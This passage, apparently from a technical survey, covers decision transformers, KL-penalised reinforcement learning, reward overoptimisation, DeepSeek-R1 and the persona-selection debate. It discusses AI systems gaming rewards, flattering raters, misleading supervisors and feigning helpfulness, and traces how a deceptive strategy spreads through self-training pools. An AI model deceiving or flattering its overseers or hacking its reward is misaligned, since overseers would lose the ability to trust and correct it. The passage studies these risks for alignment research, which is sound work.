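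Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which the method succeeds. The target return must appear in the data, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the program must lower the target by each reward it receives. If each reward is between 0 and 1, a perfect predictor falls short of its target by at most

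$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

on average, where H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from normal, and α is the share of records that reached the target. With no luck at all, ε is zero and the model gets exactly what the user asked for. But a little luck goes a long way. For ten steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise and a target that 1% of records reached, the formula gives 10.2. The highest possible return is 10, so there is no guarantee at all.

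The loss can be large in practice too. In one of their examples, a good action gives a return of 1 with 99% probability, but the recorded players chose it only 1% of the time. A bad action gives a return of 1 with 1% probability, and the players chose it the other 99% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successful records. A model asked for success picks the bad action half the time and averages 0.5, although always picking the good action would average 0.99. Asking for a different return doesn't help, because the only other possible return is 0.

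Even when luck plays no part in a task, high returns may be too rare for the model to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task of H steps in which only about one record in 10^(H/2) shows that the right first move is better. For 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. Conventional RL can learn from separate steps and combine the start of one record with the end of another. Return-conditioned models can't do this in general, because they learn from the totals of whole records. In one experiment, a goal region with a reward of 1 sat inside a larger ring with a reward of −1. Wandering paths that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so almost no record had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive total.

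### Asking for more than anyone has achieved

If no record has a return as high as the target, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine an answer. The network's output then depends on how it extrapolates. In Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for a higher return than any in the data and got one. More often, the model just achieves about the highest return it can. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) found that the hopping robot's return rose with the target up to a point and then levelled off, even for targets far above what was possible.

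That is reassuring about hopping robots, but a much more capable predictor might extrapolate further. Hubinger and colleagues like that decision transformers let users ask for exactly the level of performance they want, whereas ordinary RL just gives them "high reward in general". A careful user could stay within what the model can do safely, in effect using it as a quantilizer. But a user can just as easily request a score much higher than any the model has seen, so Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary RL in careless hands. The 1/q bound also suggests this danger, because q is close to zero for such a request and the bound then allows almost anything.

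### Retraining on its own attempts

A decision transformer trained on human records can't do much better than the best humans in them. The online decision transformer of Zheng and colleagues gets past this limit by learning from its own attempts. After ordinary training, it acts with a target of twice an expert's return. A program labels each attempt with the return it actually achieved, adds it to a pool that starts with the best of the original records, and removes the oldest record. The model then trains on the pool with nearly the same prediction loss as before, plus a term that keeps its actions varied enough to explore.

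After 200,000 steps of practice, the hopping robot improved from 67% to 98% of an expert's score, and a simulated four-legged robot in a simple maze improved from 53% to 89%. On eight sets of walking and hopping records, the model's final average was 76%. Implicit Q-learning, a leading RL method, started out ahead but gained much less from practice and finished at 75%. Practice works less well from scratch, without initial records. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) found that an online decision transformer trained from scratch did worse than simple alternatives, and that its performance fell quickly as tasks grew from 20 steps to 100.

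Some alignment researchers hoped that this kind of training would be safer than RL. A model that starts from human behaviour has habits that nobody wrote into the score. If no human in the records ever knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the score doesn't penalize it. If the model finds a deceptive strategy that scores very well, that strategy will still be a tiny part of the pool, so a predictor trained on the pool will treat deception as unusual for some time. People may then be able to notice the deception and give it a low score before it becomes common.

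How long people have to notice a deceptive strategy depends on the target. Suppose the model always aims for the top 10% of the pool, the strategy always scores that well, and each round of attempts replaces the whole pool. A strategy that starts at one in a million then becomes ten times as common every round and makes up all of the model's output in the sixth. People who check 100 attempts per round would have about a 10% chance of seeing it in the third round and a 63% chance in the fourth, which gives them some warning, but only a couple of rounds before the takeover. Another suggestion for slowing the change is to keep half of the pool filled with the original human records, which cuts the growth to fivefold per round. The strategy still takes over the model's output in the ninth round, because by then it makes up more than a tenth of the pool.

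The researchers who made this argument recognised that deception and reward hacking could eventually look both normal and high-scoring. They also worried that harmful behaviour might be so similar to good behaviour, as the model represents them, that it could appear suddenly, and that an unfamiliar situation might produce unfamiliar actions even without retraining. The method also doesn't rule out that a network trained to predict has developed its own goal and is hiding it. Hubinger and colleagues were more sceptical. They thought that training a model on outputs selected for high reward was probably "essentially the same" as RL, and that training it on its own outputs made it more likely to predict AIs instead of humans.

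Zheng and colleagues' results are also a problem for the safer version. The model scored lower with percentile targets, which would make it more like a quantilizer, than with the fixed target of twice an expert's return. It also responded much less to the target after practice. Before practice, its return rose until the target reached about 85% of an expert's score. Afterwards, the return levelled off at a target of about 10%, which suggests that the model had settled on one way of acting. If that happens in general, a user can no longer keep the model within safe limits by asking for less. None of the tasks gave the model an opportunity to deceive anyone, so the experiments do not show how quickly a dangerous strategy would spread.

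### Language models that aim for a rating

The same method works on text. People rate a collection of answers, a program puts each rating in front of its answer, and a language model trains on the result with the usual next-word loss. Given a question and a top rating, the model writes the kind of answer that raters liked. It still predicts a range of possible answers, so a user who asks several times gets varied answers. RL tends to reduce that variety because it pushes the model towards whatever scores best.

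A rating measures what raters like, which isn't always what is true. Suppose that among 1,000 answers to a question, 5 are flattering but wrong, a kind of answer that always gets the top rating, and 30 honest answers also get it. A model asked for the top rating gives a flattering answer 5 times in 35, or 14% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the original collection. That is about 29 times as often, or 1/q, where q is the share of answers with the top rating (35/1,000), and it is the largest increase the quantilizer bound allows. An optimiser that picks the kind of answer most certain to get the top rating would flatter every time. A model asked for a high rating that ordinary answers often get should exploit the raters less. But learning to predict the answers that go with every rating is harder than learning to write well-rated ones, which can make the results worse.

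Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model isn't automatically safe because it learned through supervised training to produce text matching a requested score. When a developer puts ratings in front of text, or selects text for its score, the data no longer simply reflect the world. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on such data to keep the original predictor's safety properties.

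Research on return conditioning was still active in 2025 and 2026, much of it on classical control tasks. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions on several returns at once, so that a user could ask for a high task score together with a low safety cost. *Mental Accounts for Actions* (2025) modifies how an online decision transformer weighs past information. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) drops the prediction loss during practice. Earlier methods had relied entirely on that loss or given RL only a small weight. The new method adapts GRPO and PPO, two RL algorithms that developers also use on language models, and uses the decision transformer as the starting policy.

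## What does reinforcement learning do to a predictive model?

GRPO and PPO are policy-gradient methods, which change a model's weights to raise its average reward. The effect on a predictor depends on the reward, how often the original model already produced good outputs, and how strongly the developer keeps the new model close to the original.

### One step of training

Suppose a developer wants a language model to solve mathematics problems. One step of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) works as follows:

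1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, here 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The training program changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

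If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent that works from screenshots, drops such groups from training.

The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(x)r(x) over all possible outputs x, where π(x) is the model's probability of writing x and r(x) is the reward. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

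$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities always add up to one, but it makes the estimate less noisy. Next-word training also raises log π, but it gives every text the same weight, while reinforcement learning gives a negative weight to texts that score below average.

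The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before it can learn to succeed more often. If it solves a question 15% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one success. If it solves the question one time in a million, only about one group in 60,000 will. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution, while a good predictor of mathematical text often does, which is a large part of why predictors are good starting points for agents.

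GRPO and PPO also limit how much a single update can change the model. Once the probability of a well-scored output has risen by some fraction, often 20%, raising it further in the same update does not improve the training objective. But thousands of updates can still add up to a large change.

### Credit for later effects

An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone can score the result. The probability of a whole run τ is the product of the model's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The environment's part doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it drops out of the gradient, which becomes

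$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[(R(\tau) - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Every action in the run, including the first, gets the same multiplier, R(τ) − b. The training program skips tokens the model did not write. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for example, it skips the text that tools return.

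Suppose a coding agent starts half of its runs by reading the error log and the other half by editing the code. Runs that start with the log succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%, so the average success rate is 40%. The multiplier is 0.6 after a successful run and −0.4 after a failed one. Reading the log first therefore gets an average push of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2, and editing first gets −0.2. The model learns to read the log first, although nobody specified that logs are useful or scored that action by itself.

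RL also reinforces actions that earn reward by influencing people. If a misleading message early in a run leads a supervisor to approve the result at the end, training makes that message more likely. Next-word training has no comparable effect, because the text it trains on is fixed in advance. RL therefore selects outputs for their outcomes, which makes the model an agent.

The method is noisy, because a useless action in a successful run gets as much credit as the decisive one, and these errors cancel out only over many runs. Scoring each step would help, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains why this is usually hard for agents. A person can check a line of algebra by itself, while the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model on tasks where a program could already work out the right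 moves, and used that program to score each action. In all three training environments, the model did better than when it was rewarded only for the outcome, but few real tasks have such a program.

The alternative is to collect many runs. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used 259,200 runs on tasks that took an average of 42.5 turns, and rewarded only the outcome. Cutting attempts per task from 32 to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, but it also cut the total number of runs to a quarter, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

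### The KL penalty and its optimum

If the reward is even slightly wrong, a model that maximises it may end up far from anything people wanted. A common precaution is to charge the model for moving away from the original predictor, π₀. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become:

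$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The training objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where β sets the price of moving away. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

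Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. Under π\*, the probability of each output is its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

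Suppose a predictor has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 and rewards 0, 1 and 5. With β = 1, the weights are 0.90, 0.099 × 2.72 = 0.269 and 0.001 × 148 = 0.148. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.318, gives probabilities of 68%, 20% and 11%. The table shows the optimum for several values of β.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 5 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
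| Original predictor | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 84% | 15% | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 68% | 20% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93% | 4.69 | 6.2 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 6.9 |

The change is abrupt because halving β squares the factor exp(reward/β). For the rare output, the factor goes from 148 to about 22,000. That output may be a brilliant solution, which the developer would welcome, or a trick that fools the reward program. If it is a trick, halving β has turned a model that almost never cheats into one that nearly always does.

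### RL as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, where the original predictor is the prior and exp(reward/β) is the evidence. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the optimum, because Z absorbs it, so we can shift the highest reward to zero. Then exp(reward/β) is between 0 and 1 for each output, like the probability that a judge would accept it.

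In the example with β = 1, such a judge would always accept the rare output, accept the middle one 1.8% of the time and accept the common one 0.67% of the time. A program could sample from the original predictor and keep the outputs the judge accepts. Of these, 11% would be the rare output, 20% the middle one and 68% the common one. This is exactly the optimal distribution, and reaching it takes no training. But the program would keep only about one sample in 113, whereas a trained model produces such outputs directly.

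On this view, KL-penalised RL works much like a prompt, conditioning the predictor on the information that the output meets the judge's standard. Hubinger and colleagues add that a stronger penalty makes the update smaller, as weaker evidence would. The next section discusses whether models that have been through RL still behave like predictors.

Conditioning and RL can give different results when luck affects the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for distributions over whole sequences of states, but an agent can't choose such a distribution freely if the environment partly determines it. In the earlier gamble, a safe action always yields a reward of 5 and a risky one yields 10 one time in ten. A decision transformer that favours high returns exponentially, with κ = 1, gambles 94% of the time. RL with the corresponding penalty, β = 1, averages over the luck before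 applying the exponential, so it compares e⁵ with e¹ and gambles only 1.8% of the time. The Bayesian reading is therefore exact for a single written answer, where the model chooses every token, but needs this correction for an agent in an unpredictable world.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that other methods of moving a model towards such a target work about as well without RL, while RL without the penalty ruins the model. They also acknowledge that their account leaves some regularities unexplained, such as why the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

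### Why training may not reach the optimum

The proof describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find. If the example also included an output with an original probability of one in a billion and a reward of 30, the optimal policy with β = 1 would produce that output more than 99.9% of the time. But a model can't learn from an output it never produces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with large-scale RL, learned from about 5.3 million sampled answers. A run of that size would have about a 0.5% chance of producing the billion-to-one output even once, assuming its probability stayed the same. If the output is a catastrophic trick, limited sampling offers some protection, but that protection weakens as runs get longer or the predictor gets better at finding tricks.

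Training can also make a model's outputs much less varied, which is called mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues stress that, without a penalty, this would happen even if the reward were perfect and the search had missed nothing, because variety does not itself raise the average reward. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and programming in which RL made text less fluent or more repetitive. As the table shows, a small β has nearly the same effect as no penalty.

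Mode collapse also hinders further learning, because if a model always gives the same answer, there are no others to compare it with. The smallest of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) stopped producing varied outputs during RL on mathematics, so the developers alternated mathematics with coding. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a model went through the same 363 tasks a second and third time, and its outputs became less varied before its performance fell.

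### Rewards that are wrong

Even a perfectly executed update goes wrong if the evidence is bad. In RL from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one.

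The true score, meaning the large model's, first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest reward-model score. The best-of-n formula predicts that all the gain in true score is gone at four times the KL divergence where the true score peaked. For RL, the formula predicts this at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

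Larger reward models and more data raised the peak true score. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not change the true score at any given KL divergence from the initial model. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Their experiment can't capture the errors of human raters, because they counted the large model's scores as always right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest precedent for its work.

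Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can work, even in theory, depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, even though its true value may be no better than the original model's.

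For example, suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to 1% gains about 15 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead raises the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also gains about 15, with a KL divergence of just 0.0003 nats. If the rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, Z is infinite, so there is no optimum for the Bayesian reading to describe.

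Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimum grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They find the same contrast between heavy and light tails when a model is conditioned on a high reward, so decision transformers would not escape the problem.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. An automated search found inputs with unusually high rewards, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. This is good news, but Gao and colleagues still saw overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in practice depend on the true value, which would violate the independence assumption of their positive result. They conclude that the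 KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

### Staying close to a predictor of trusted people

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a predictor, but the goal is for it to stay close to the trusted people the predictor imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the predictor and still far from those people. Suppose a careful operator would never switch off an alarm, but a predictor with limited data gives switching it off a probability of 0.1%. A policy that switches off the alarm 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor and an infinite one from the operator.

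Their main theorem concerns new situations and assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of the data and more weight to shorter programs. One of these programs imitates the trusted people. A slightly longer one imitates them until an unprecedented event occurs, then maximises reward. Both make the same predictions until that event, so earlier data cannot reduce the longer program's weight relative to the shorter one's. If the longer program is Δ bits longer, the predictor must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.

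A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a total KL divergence of only about Δ bits. If Δ is 100, that is 69 nats, however long the policy keeps maximising reward. Over a million tokens, this averages 0.00007 nats per token, which is why Cohen and colleagues urge developers to watch the total rather than the amount per token. More training data hardly helps, because it makes simple unprecedented events rarer but the complexity of those that remain grows extremely slowly.

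The theorem proves that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within a small KL budget, but not that RL will find it. The claim that this policy is dangerous rests on a separate assumption, that nearly maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward. The ideal predictor also can't be built, but Cohen and colleagues see it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, so they expect better predictors to come closer to having the problem.

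They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model with no training after pretraining. An RL agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a fixed length and a strict limit on total KL divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. It used most of the 20 nats in the first few exchanges, after which the predictor assigned high probability to continued silence.

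With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment shows that RL can amplify a simple behaviour that the predictor failed to rule out, though the only harm in this case was a rude teacher. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not confirm the theory's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

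They propose a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. If three explanations give an action 20%, 1% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. They prove that, with high probability, a KL limit relative to this predictor is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version, and the limit would also hold back an agent that could safely do better than people. A quantilizer needs something similar, because its guarantee is only as good as the predictor it samples from.

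### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Many of the problems with learned rewards disappear if a program can check the outcome. A reward of 0 or 1 for a mathematical answer has no extreme values, and there is no model of human taste to exploit, although the program can still check the wrong thing. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how capable such rewards can make a predictor.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The developers skipped the usual stage of training on examples of good answers because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model was rewarded for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but not for the content of the reasoning.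 A program checked each result by comparing it with the known answer or by running code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because, in its experience, models tend to exploit them during large-scale RL.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The answers also grew much longer, up to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. During training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

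R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built a more polished version, DeepSeek-R1, with several more stages of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how much a judge likes the answers, where R1-Zero had scored 24.7%. In the last round of RL, DeepSeek used learned reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

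The KL penalty in R1-Zero's training was very weak, with a coefficient β of 0.001. At that value, the formula for the optimum allows a reward difference of 1 to change the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of e^1000. (GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula isn't exact here.) DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, π₀, with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. If training reaches the optimum each time, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. In the example with three outputs, training with β = 1, resetting the reference and training again gives the same result as training once with β = 0.5, so the rare output ends up at 93% instead of 11%. In Bayesian terms, this counts the same evidence twice. With these resets, the penalty slows the model's movement away from the original without limiting the total distance. DeepSeek said it updated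 the reference to balance room for exploration against stability.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that RL can greatly improve a predictor without human examples of reasoning, but the predictor had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained many answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek credits the base model with producing plausible solutions for RL to select.

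Researchers disagree about how much RL adds beyond such selection. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so RL could greatly raise its success rate without enabling it to solve anything new. *RLVP* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the original models matched RL-trained ones when both had many attempts. But *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on tasks with many turns, trained agents kept outperforming the models they started from as the number of attempts increased. This held for three RL algorithms and several kinds of model. One likely reason is that success in a long task requires many good decisions in a row, which a model without RL training almost never makes by chance.

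### Training agents in 2026

Developers now apply the same method to agents that use tools, with the scaffold as part of the training environment. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine, an isolated computer or a conversation with a simulated user, and a program scored the outcome. The team then merged the copies' weights into one model. It had already included records of agents at work in a late stage of next-word training, so part of the conversion happened before RL began.

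Some developers train a model on other agents' successes before starting reinforcement learning (RL). *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* used 3,000 high-scoring runs by another company's model, Kimi-K2.6, for this first stage. This makes the model more likely to succeed in some of its first RL attempts.

KL penalties in this kind of training are weak or absent. *DeepTool* (2026), on using tools while reasoning, sets the penalty strength β to 0, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* uses 0.001, and *APEX-Searcher* (2026) uses 0.01. Even at 0.01, a difference of 1 in reward can change the relative probability of two answers by a factor of e^100. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. PPO usually applies the penalty to each token, and DeepSeek suggested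 that this can discourage long answers because the total penalty grows with length.

These choices make sense if the reward is reliable, since in that case staying close to the original predictor mainly lowers performance. But they mean that the mathematics of KL-penalised RL offers little assurance about today's agents, because the training objective no longer ties them closely to what the predictor would have done. Any human habits they keep remain because removing them would not have increased the reward or because training did not run for long enough.

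Runs have also become long. *Li²SAO* (2026) trains coding agents on tasks with up to 300 turns and an hour of work. A few runs take far longer than the rest, and waiting for them would leave expensive chips idle. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by updating the model while other runs are still going. A run may then start with one version of the model and end with a newer one, and the training program has to correct for this. A crashed container or a faulty file system can also make a good run look like a failure, so the system filters out runs that failed for such reasons.

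The reward is often the hardest part of reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that checking what an agent did is frequently a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability. It also notes that developers who release a research agent usually publish the model and its training data but not a runnable version of the reward. Without that, outsiders cannot check what the agent's training selected for.

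## After reinforcement learning, is the model still a predictor?

A model trained by RL is an agent in the sense that training has selected its outputs for their results. But it may still produce those outputs by prediction. On one account, RL picks out a character that the predictor could already portray, and the trained model predicts what that character would do. On the other, RL builds a system that has its own goals and uses its knowledge of people and text to pursue them. Most of the evidence so far fits the first account better, but few of the experiments involve the long tasks where the second is most plausible.

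### Two accounts of the trained model

Hubinger and colleagues called the first account the RLHF (RL from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the trained model is still a predictor, now conditioned on something the reward selected. The hypothesis goes further than the Bayesian reading of RL because it is about what real training produces and how the resulting model behaves on inputs that training never covered.

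Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a looser version in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how products such as Claude behave. Marks and colleagues allow that training may also add other things, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever persona is speaking. They think the strict view, that all later training amounts to conditioning, goes further than the evidence supports.

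The second account starts from the fact that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. RL has trained programs from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A language model, unlike those programs, has already learned to predict people before RL begins. This requires some machinery for modelling long-term plans, and Hubinger and colleagues warned that RL might repurpose that machinery so that the model pursues long-term plans itself.

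Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities between the two accounts. The "shoggoth", named after a fictional alien creature, is at one end. It has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. The "operating system" is at the other end. It runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. A "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray, falls in between. If developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, the model could portray a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case the system misleads the user although none of its characters is lying, so studying the characters would not reveal the deception.

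The difference matters most in situations that training did not cover. If the first account is right, developers can predict how the Assistant will act from the sort of person it is. For example, a character who dislikes answering harmful questions will probably also dislike being retrained to answer them. If the network has a goal of its own, its good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence of what it will do when bad behaviour would serve that goal better.

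A predictor that predicts a deceptive AI can be just as dangerous as a real deceptive agent, but developers have more ways to change it. Its apparent goals depend on the goals it predicts such an AI would have, so new information about deceptive AIs should change them. A real deceptive agent would keep its goal even after learning that most other deceptive agents have a different one.

### The identification problem

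Even if the first account is right, developers need to know which character they have selected. Suppose they reward a model for helpful answers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model could end up conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI" or on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{pretending} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{pretending})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{pretending})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{helpful})}$$

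If both characters would give the same answers during training, the last factor is 1, so odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the sincere character would still be 99 to 1 after a million rewarded answers. Training can change the odds only where the characters behave differently and the reward reflects the difference.

Some rewards are also hard to translate into a condition. Rewarding a model for camera images that contain a cat amounts to conditioning on a cat being there. But if people reward images they find beautiful, the model might condition on a more beautiful world, on the tastes of these particular raters, or on somebody who wants to please them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has the desired property and using its logarithm as the reward, which gives the update a known meaning. This would not help distinguish between two characters who earn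 the same reward.

Developers can also try to change the starting odds by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, as Marks and colleagues recommend. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who put more descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour into the pretraining data and found that the finished assistant's behaviour shifted in the same direction.

### Tests that could tell them apart

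Hubinger has proposed several behavioural tests. No published study appears to have run them in the form he described, but some experiments come close.

One test is to tell the model what most helpful AIs do. A predictor of helpful AIs should then change its behaviour more than an agent that is trying to be helpful. The agent should also change somewhat, because what other helpful AIs do is evidence about what helps people. The test can therefore only rank models by how much they resemble predictors. It also fails if the model doesn't believe what it is told.

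Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A predictor would do this, but an agent following instructions might too. Hubinger's late-2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, mentions a more relevant experiment. He and his colleagues trained a model on documents about a kind of AI that panders to reward models. They then trained it to show some of the habits described in the documents, and it picked up the others as well. This is fairly good evidence for the predictor account, since an agent with unrelated goals would have little reason to copy habits that nobody rewarded.

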